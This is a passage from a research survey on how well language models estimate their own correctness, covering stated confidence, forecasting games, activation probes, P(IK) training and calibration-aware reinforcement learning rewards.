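The traces came from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, which attempted each question 128 times. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers used 600 questions for training, 300 for tuning and 300 for testing. NeuralConf beat average tail confidence at every input length they tried, from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They did not compare the network with trace length as a predictor of correctness. The network might partly infer length, since only short traces fit into the input whole. In one analysis,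 however, they used only traces of at least 2,048 tokens, cut to the same length, and the network's internal representations still separated correct traces from incorrect ones more clearly than the raw curves did.

Using the scores to weight votes is a test of whether the network can tell apart attempts at the same question, and there the gains were tiny:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU (science and mathematics exams) |
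|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Tail confidence, top 90% of traces | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

With 300 test questions, NeuralConf's advantage over majority voting is about two questions on GSM8K, one on MATH and two on MMLU. Accuracy was nearly the same across five training runs, but a different set of 300 questions could easily change the results by more than one or two questions. A vote over 128 traces also leaves little room for improvement, since most of its remaining errors are probably ones the model makes consistently.

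Liu and colleagues report evidence that NeuralConf generalises to new questions from the same benchmark, answered by the same model, but no tests of whether a network trained on one model or benchmark can accurately score traces from another. They also applied the same training procedure to ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions that include tempting wrong options and test reasoning about logical arguments. The network's predictions were only modestly better than chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but much better with a 7-billion-parameter model. How useful the confidence curve is therefore depends on both the task and the model that produced it.

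## Confidence that models state or show in their choices

Researchers compute entropy and agreement from a model's output. They can instead ask the model how likely it is to be right, or offer it a choice whose better option depends on whether it will be right. The replies are usually overconfident, but most models' confidence distinguishes their successes from their failures somewhat better than chance.

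### Ways of asking

| Request | Outline of the prompt | What the reply can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Shows a question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The researcher reads off the probability of "(A)". | The question and the proposed answer |
| Stated percentage | Asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 | Everything the model has written so far, including other answers it considered |
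| Forecast | Asks how likely the model is to solve a problem, or whether it wants to try, without solving it | The problem alone |
| Judgement during or after a task | Asks how likely it is that the work will succeed or has succeeded | The work so far, with any error messages |

P(True) comes from the next-token distribution, so it can take any value between 0 and 1, but the researcher needs access to the model's probabilities. Any model can be asked to state a percentage, but models tend to give a few high numbers. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put its confidence in the bands around 85% and 95% for more than 80% of its answers to trivia questions. The form of the reply also affects how often a model overstates its confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that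 wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it replied in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to choose a number.

Reasoning models are hard to test on predicting their own success, because a model can solve the problem in its hidden trace before it replies. It is then judging an answer it already has rather than predicting whether it will find one.

### Judging a proposed answer

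*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested P(True) on four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, arithmetic problems and GSM8K word problems, completed passages of text and wrote short programs. Each model then judged its own answers.

Larger models were generally better at this. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. But without marked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did little for discrimination. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Larger models'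 mistakes are presumably more plausible, which makes their own answers harder for them to judge.

Showing the model several of its own answers before asking whether a proposed answer is correct improved its judgements considerably on tasks with short answers, and less on word problems and programs. In one example, the prompt asks who the third US president was, lists five sampled answers (Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each), and then asks whether James Monroe is correct. The list probably helps by showing the model which answers recur, much as majority voting does, and recurrence is harder to see among programs than among names.

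P(True) is a model's estimate of whether a piece of text correctly answers a question, which is a fact about the world. The model has no explicit way of knowing that it wrote the text. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained models to forecast whether they would know an answer, an estimate called P(IK).

In the same study, a model trained further on human preferences looked badly calibrated. Raising its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. With two options, this turns a probability of 99% into 86% and leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The training had evidently exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it.

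Chatbot users normally see only what the model writes, and later work found the confidence that models state in writing much less reliable. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports stated confidence far above accuracy in instruction-tuned models. When researchers asked GPT-4-turbo to reconsider, it changed 83% of its correct answers and only a slightly larger share of its wrong ones. Looking at the wrong answers alone would make the model seem good at correcting itself.

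### Forecasting success on programming tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models' forecasts. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 Python tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The researchers warned the models that wrongly predicting success could have very serious consequences, and allowed only a number in reply. The models attempted the tasks in separate runs.

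Every model overestimated its success rate, but most discriminated better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models did not forecast better than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better, although most of them had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

The second experiment tested whether experience helps. A model received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for an incorrect one. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier offers and results stayed in the prompt. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average.

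By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but all the models continued to predict success more than half the time. Discrimination improved only slightly, if at all, so most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer offers. Being more selective can raise profits even if the model's ranking of tasks never changes. For example, a model that accepts the half it rates highest and solves 70% of those earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20 per offer.

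Two features of the design limit what the game can show about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew the offers from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed, so a model could have chosen well just by knowing what is hard for models in general. They also told the models to treat failure on an accepted job as a sign of overconfidence. Sonnet may have been following this advice, though GPT-4.1 received it too.

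Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided almost rationally, given their inflated estimates. Part of their evidence is weak. They found the stated probability p above which a model accepted offers, and used it to work out how much the model valued each level of wealth w:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

They then checked that the value u rises with wealth, as it should for a rational agent. But the equation can be rearranged as

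p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

The check cannot fail, because if one extra dollar has positive value, so does every other, whatever p is. A simple threshold on stated confidence predicted nearly all the decisions, which is better evidence. But this may show only that the replies were consistent, since the model wrote its percentage just before its decision.

In the third experiment, models fixed bugs in real software, making up to 70 tool calls on each of 499 tasks. After every call, they estimated their chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Several recovered when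 asked to reflect on the finished work. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

### Reasoning before judging

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved models' confidence estimates. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model solved a question, assessed its confidence step by step, and chose one of ten bands from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three metrics (ECE, Brier score and AUROC).

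Greater skill doesn't explain the difference. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.721 against 0.643). To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited a DeepSeek model's traces on trivia questions and asked again for its answer and confidence. Accuracy stayed between 70% and 73% across these edits.

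| Trace the model received | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives mattered most for calibration. With a trace that led straight to the answer, the model was no better calibrated than with no trace. Thinking explicitly about confidence added little. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but improved its discrimination, because it stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% for almost every answer, and the answers at 65% were usually wrong.

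Ordinary models benefited too. Three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning raised GLM-4's AUROC on trivia from 0.631 to 0.796 and lowered its ECE from 0.150 to 0.029.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how long one DeepSeek model reasoned on 270 questions by cutting its reasoning short at a fixed budget or adding the word "Wait" to prolong it. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy hardly changed (51% and 53%). On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.73. Semantic entropy over ten short answers used a similar number of tokens and did better, at 0.89 on factual questions and 0.86 on mathematics, though the answers it selected were less accurate.

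Podolak and Verma also gave the traces to a second model, GPT-4o-mini. With long traces, its uncertainty predicted the first model's errors almost as well (0.841) as the first model's own stated confidence did (0.851). The experiment supports the claim that the first model could report little of its uncertainty without exploring possible answers. Podolak and Verma go further, concluding that the model has no hidden sense of its uncertainty and must explore before it can report any. But a network's activations may contain information that the model fails to put into words, as the probe in Tan and colleagues' study of repeated errors suggested.

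These benefits are compatible with the results on programming tasks. Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off in their first two experiments, because the models could otherwise have solved the tasks before forecasting. Those conditions were close to Podolak and Verma's test without reasoning, where stated confidence was also weak. In the software experiment the models could reason, but success was harder to predict. When a model considers three possible names for a trivia answer, its uncertainty is visible in its reasoning, but halfway through a repair it has only one partial solution, whose success depends on steps it has yet to take and on tests that run only after it submits.

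The comparisons also differ, because Yoon and colleagues compared models that share a base model, whereas Barkan and colleagues mostly compared models that differ in many ways. Barkan and colleagues did run GPT-5.1 both with and without reasoning, and its discrimination was significantly better at the end of the tasks than at the start only without reasoning. Improved confidence can still be too high. Yoon and colleagues' reasoning models had an ECE of about 0.20 to 0.29 on the harder of their two factual sets.

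### Recent frontier models

On question-answering tests, the best models of 2025 and 2026 are fairly well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.067 for GPT-5, compared with 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models. More reasoning did not clearly help GPT-5, whose ECE was 0.078 at low effort and 0.076 at high effort. Yoon and colleagues also found that lengthening a reasoning model's trace did not reliably improve its calibration, so most of the benefit may come from reasoning at all rather than from reasoning longer.

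Discrimination varies more, and newer or larger models do not always score higher. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports AUROC for 33 models on MMLU exam questions. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.806 and GPT-5.4 only 0.649, while GPT-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, reached 0.793. On mathematics, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) found values between 0.56 and 0.69 for four cheaper commercial models.

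Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence values, averaging about 92%, and was right 89.4% of the time. The automatic marker rejected some correct answers because of their format, so GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

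Overconfidence is much greater on long tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models forecast their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. Forecasts made before the work tended to distinguish successes from failures better than ordinary reviews afterwards, although the reviewer had more information. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

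In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents averaged 77% confidence halfway through their tasks but completed only 31% of them. Their average confidence had fallen to 65% by the end, so agents don't always grow more overconfident as they work. At both points, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, which means the agents weren't underconfident in any confidence band.

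Part of the contrast between questions and long tasks may arise because models tend to state high confidence, which looks like good calibration when their success rates are high.

Open mathematical problems are an extreme case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance on each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. Over the next three weeks, the model solved nine of the remaining 87, compared with the roughly 54 implied by its estimates.

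| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Stating 10% for every problem would have given a Brier score of about 0.09. The model's most common mistake was to treat a plausible way of simplifying a problem as nearly a full proof. The design also favours overconfidence, because a model that selects the problems it rates most highly will tend to select ones it has overrated.

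The model's ratings were more useful for ranking the problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.714. With only nine successes, however, the uncertainty range for the AUROC is roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The true range is probably wider, because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related problems.

### Inferring confidence from delegation

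A model may state high confidence because people usually do so in similar text, regardless of what information it has about its own answer. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoids relying on stated confidence by borrowing an approach from research on animals, which can show uncertainty by declining a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, a model and an imaginary teammate try to answer as many questions correctly as possible. The model first sees which of 50 earlier questions the teammate got right. For each new question, it either answers or delegates to the teammate. A model with access to its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong, which Ackerman identified with a separate baseline test.

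The study covered 17 models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 without reasoning and Grok 3. The models answered 447 scientific reasoning questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

A model could also do well by delegating questions that look hard. To allow for this, Ackerman used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things move together after removing what a third explains. For the decision to answer d, baseline correctness c and visible difficulty z, it is

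r(d, c given z) = [r(d, c) − r(d, z) × r(c, z)] / √[(1 − r(d, z)²) × (1 − r(c, z)²)]

If decisions and correctness correlate at 0.4, and each correlates at 0.5 with visible difficulty, the partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2. Ackerman controlled for each question's subject or topic, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, plus human difficulty ratings for GPQA and answer type for SimpleQA. Where token probabilities were available, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

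Many models still had a significant partial correlation, but the highest was only 0.3, and few models had one on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better. Ackerman then replaced baseline correctness with the entropy of the model's baseline answer, to test whether decisions followed the model's uncertainty even when that uncertainty poorly predicted whether the answer was correct. The highest correlation was then almost 0.5.

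A weak signal of correctness limits how high this correlation can go, so a maximum of 0.3 is less poor than it looks. In the baseline test, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75. If a model is right half the time and has a bell-curve signal with an AUROC of 0.70, its decisions will have a correlation of only about 0.29 with correctness, even if it uses the signal perfectly.

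Models also used visible cues badly. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Some models were also reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a higher team score than either partner would have had alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

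Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. Their stated confidence tracked visible difficulty more closely than their decisions to delegate did, and in most cases tracked baseline entropy less closely. When models had to choose between answering and delegating before producing any answer, the link between delegation and entropy weakened but generally remained. This suggests that models have access to some information about their uncertainty without exploring possible answers at length, contrary to Podolak and Verma's stronger conclusion.

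### Factual and reasoning questions

Ackerman expected people to find it easier to tell at a glance whether they know a fact than whether they can solve a reasoning problem. Early results suggested the reverse for models. In the interim report *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on GPQA, which tests reasoning, but only two did on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall.

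These sets differed in format as well as content, since GPQA questions had four answer options and SimpleQA questions had none. When Ackerman added options to the factual questions, several models that had failed succeeded. Removing the options from the reasoning questions made most models do worse. The accuracy measure also penalised models for delegating too much or too little, and for changing right answers to wrong ones during the game. In the later study, which measured how well decisions tracked correctness, neither the type of question nor the format made a significant difference. The models therefore showed no advantage on factual questions, although Ackerman did not test whether people have one.

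### Predicting one's own answer

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer, not whether it knows if that answer is right. The model sees a question from the baseline test, but not its earlier answer. The prompt states, truthfully or not, that the earlier answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To comply, the model must work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

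Some answers change merely because the prompt is different. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, which told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. The score is

(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it scores 0.375. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Again, the type of question made no significant difference.

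A model could also raise its score by guessing, by choosing an implausible option or by answering more erratically. Ackerman tested these explanations on multiple-choice questions with 12 model versions whose token probabilities were available. Guessing would have given chance accuracy on questions the model originally got wrong, but every version whose score rose did better than chance. A model choosing implausible options would rarely have picked its second choice from the baseline test, and one answering erratically would have had higher entropy than in that test. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all three tests on both question sets. GPT-4.1, for example, moved to its baseline second choice on 57% of the GPQA answers it changed, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other options.

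The models that did well at predicting and avoiding their own answers were not generally the ones that did well at delegating, so judging whether an answer will be right and predicting what it will be are probably separate abilities. Models were also more likely to change an answer when their original uncertainty was high. They most often repeated their confident answers, even though these should be the easiest to predict and so to avoid.

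## Training models to predict their own accuracy

Models are poor at reporting how likely they are to answer correctly, even when their token probabilities or activations contain useful information about it. Researchers can train a model to report that information, or train a separate predictor to extract it. Both approaches learn from questions with known answers, so their usefulness depends on whether they still work on different questions.

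### P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues trained their base models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing one. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". The forecast q came from an extra output on the network, read at the last token of the question. The training penalty over the 30 copies is

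−(20 ln q + 10 ln(1 − q))

which is smallest at q = 2/3, the model's success rate on that question. "Know" is a slightly generous word for this. Asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model could succeed about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model's forecasts. The broader training covered the first four tasks, and neither version trained on GSM8K.

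| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over best to arithmetic, perhaps because large numbers make a hard sum easy to recognise. Calibration carried over less well than ranking. Training on trivia mostly produced forecasts that were too low on other tasks, and the broader training made them too high on GSM8K.

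The forecasts also changed with the material in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On GSM8K, longer extracts from a correct solution generally raised P(IK). Flawed solutions raised it less, and solutions to other problems lowered it. A forecaster that had learned only which topics are hard would not show these changes, because the topic stays the same.

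### Probes that read the question

Training P(IK) changes the whole network. A probe leaves the network as it is and learns only to interpret its activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds. They recorded a vector of activations, h, as the model finished reading each question, and averaged the vectors separately for questions it went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. The difference between the two averages gives a direction w. With m as the midpoint between the averages, the score for a new question is

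score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

A higher score means the activations look more like those that preceded right answers. Training on just 160 trivia questions was enough to produce a robust probe, and 2,560 questions worked as well as the full set of about 48,500.

Across six models, probes trained on trivia also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, where they beat both the models' stated confidence and classifiers given only the text of the question. They were close to chance on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness have different directions in the network, but the trivia probes had their largest lead over the alternatives, 28 to 39 points of AUROC, on simple sums, which is evidence against this explanation. The probes seem to fail on GSM8K because its problems take several steps.

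Training probes on mathematics helps, but less when the model reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations recorded before the model began its response. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with three reasoning settings, using majority votes over five attempts. From the lowest setting to the highest, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64, presumably because the outcome depends more on what happens in the reasoning trace when the model reasons for longer. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information may remain in a form that a linear probe misses. However, the non-linear probe did much worse than the linear one at predicting the model's success rate on each problem.

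### Probes on mathematical reasoning traces

A probe can also read the activations while the model is reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied six open-weight reasoning models, which often reach an answer, question it and try again within a single trace. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had a second model extract the answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. They then trained the probe, a small network, to predict from the activations at the end of each part whether its answer was right.

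To test transfer, they applied probes trained on one set of problems to other sets. The table shows AUROC, with expected calibration error in brackets, for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

| Training problems | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
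| Logic puzzles | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes trained on GSM8K and MATH work almost equally well on either. On AIME, a harder competition, they still rank answers fairly well, but their probabilities are off by 25 to 28 points on average. Zhang and colleagues describe transfer between logic and mathematics as unreliable. In the table, however, the logic probe ranks answers better on all three mathematics sets than on the puzzles it trained on, though the puzzles may be harder to predict. Its probabilities are poorly calibrated on mathematics.

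The probes could also predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. On MATH, their accuracy was 79% at the end of a part and 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way through. The early predictions may reflect information about the coming answer, or only how hard the problem is. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because Bulut's reconstruction of an early-reading probe fell to chance among attempts at the same problem.

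Tracking how a probe's output changes along the trace does not solve the transfer problem. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), this method beat a single reading by 6.3 points on average when the test problems came from a MATH category absent from training. But for five Qwen and Llama models, it gave no advantage when the probe was trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, or the reverse.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured how much a probe adds to what is visible in the text. On hard math problems, their probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether two Qwen3 models' answers were correct. A classifier using eleven features of the written trace, such as how often the model checks its work, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probe's lead fell short of the 0.05 they had decided beforehand to require as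 evidence that it used information from the activations.

They also sorted the wrong traces by restarting each one from many points, usually eight times per point. In some traces the right answer was out of reach from the start, in some it stayed within reach to the end, and in others a single step put it out of reach. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of the traces ruined by a single step, to nearly the same share of those out of reach from the start, and to 47% of those that stayed within reach. The probe therefore overrated traces most often when they could no longer reach the right answer, although a fresh attempt could still have solved the problems where a single step did the damage. A differently trained probe on the same activations scored traces ruined by a single step below those that stayed within reach, so the error comes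 at least partly from the first probe's training and not from the activations.

### What a trained forecast follows

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They trained ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on five versions of three question sets: general exam questions with four or ten answer options, medical questions with four, and arithmetic questions with four or ten. They held out whole topics, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and easy multiplication, for testing.

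The models answered without reasoning, so a single run of the network gave the probability of every option, and accuracy on a question means the probability of the right one. Each model learned to predict this accuracy before answering, using a linear probe at the end of the network and a small set of adjustable weights inside it. The percentages the models stated before training had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04), but after training the correlation averaged 0.73 on held-out topics.

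To see where the forecasts came from, Yax and colleagues compared them with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are. For M options with entropy H,

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01. The entropy is −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.168 nats. Dividing by ln 4 = 1.386 gives 0.12, so consistency is about 0.88. If the 97% were on the right option, accuracy would be 0.97, but consistency would still be 0.88.

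The table shows how strongly the forecasts of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated with each quantity on held-out topics.

| Questions and position of the probe | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, end of network | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, end of network | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medical, middle of network | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic, middle of network | 0.86 | 0.88 |

With the probe at the end, forecasts followed consistency on medical questions and accuracy on arithmetic. The same split appeared across the ten models. On exam and medical questions, forecasts correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by 0.12 on average. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27.

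Yax and colleagues attribute the split to distance from the training questions. Easy multiplication is much like the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set, whereas ophthalmology is a new subject. They tested this by applying every trained model to all five variants. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy more closely than consistency on arithmetic (by 0.23), but followed consistency more closely on exam and medical questions (by 0.14). Models trained on exam or medical questions followed consistency more closely everywhere (by 0.13). Forecasts for individual questions also tended to be closer to consistency the further the question was from the training set. Models learned to follow consistency early in training. On the exam and medical sets, they later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to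 the held-out topics.

If a model can't tell its confident errors from its confident right answers, it is sensible for it to base its accuracy forecasts on how consistently it answers. Suppose a model answers 100 unfamiliar four-option questions, giving 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others, and its preferred option is right on 80 of them. Its accuracy is then 0.97 on those 80 questions and 0.01 on the other 20. The single forecast with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.78, which is far too high for the 20 errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has an accuracy of 0.25 whichever is right. This would explain why Qwen3.5-9B never forecast less than 25% on medical questions, although its accuracy was often lower because it repeatedly chose the same wrong option.

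A probe at the end of the network might copy consistency from the answer probabilities, which the network computes at that point, so the researchers retrained everything with the probe in the middle. The forecasts' average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but on exam and medical questions they followed consistency as before. On arithmetic, the forecasts had correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency, but that gap shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. Information about consistency is evidently available well before the output, while learning to predict accuracy on familiar questions seems to need the later layers.

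Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state that exists for any question. They call tracking accuracy "third-person", because it is more like the record an observer could build by watching the model answer similar questions. They suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case its internal state would not distinguish the two. Tan and colleagues' probe did detect many errors that a model repeated in every sample, but it may have done so by learning which kinds of questions the model gets wrong. The evidence also doesn't fully support the "first-person" label, because the experiment behind it did not test whether a different model could learn to predict the same consistency.

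The study covers small models compressed to 4-bit precision, answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning traces. The rise from 0.04 to 0.73 overstates the effect of training alone, because it compares a percentage the model stated in words before training with a probe's output afterward. The consistency of the model's own answers, which needs no training to measure, would be a more demanding baseline. The added weights also left the network unable to answer questions, so each forecaster was an altered copy of the model predicting the original's performance.

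### Rewards for honest confidence

A chatbot has to answer and state its confidence in the same response. Reinforcement learning can train both, provided that the reward doesn't encourage exaggeration. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q. Under the Brier penalty, the model loses (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

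Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. At p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between confidence and outcome, which averages 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the model would do better by exaggerating its confidence.

But the Brier penalty alone would reward a model for giving an answer it knows to be wrong with 0% confidence, which costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with a point for a right answer, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

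reward = c − (q − c)²

An honest model's expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true probability of being correct. The logarithmic penalty, another common choice, doesn't guarantee this. With the same one-point bonus, an answer honestly reported at 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence would score zero.

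The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in two experiments, one on mathematics problems and the other on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs. The comparison model received the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Training and test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
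| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

On HotpotQA, the comparison model's expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate, as happens when a model assigns near-certain confidence to every answer. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. It also prompted the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. With the same prompt, the comparison model's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.34, while the RLCR model's was 0.09 without the analysis.

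On mathematics, a second network trained to grade the comparison model's solutions was better than RLCR at separating correct answers from errors, with an AUROC of 0.78. Both methods had an ECE of 0.10. RLCR reached the same AUROC only after Damani and colleagues trained the model on 500 worked examples with written analyses of uncertainty, and this version was less accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

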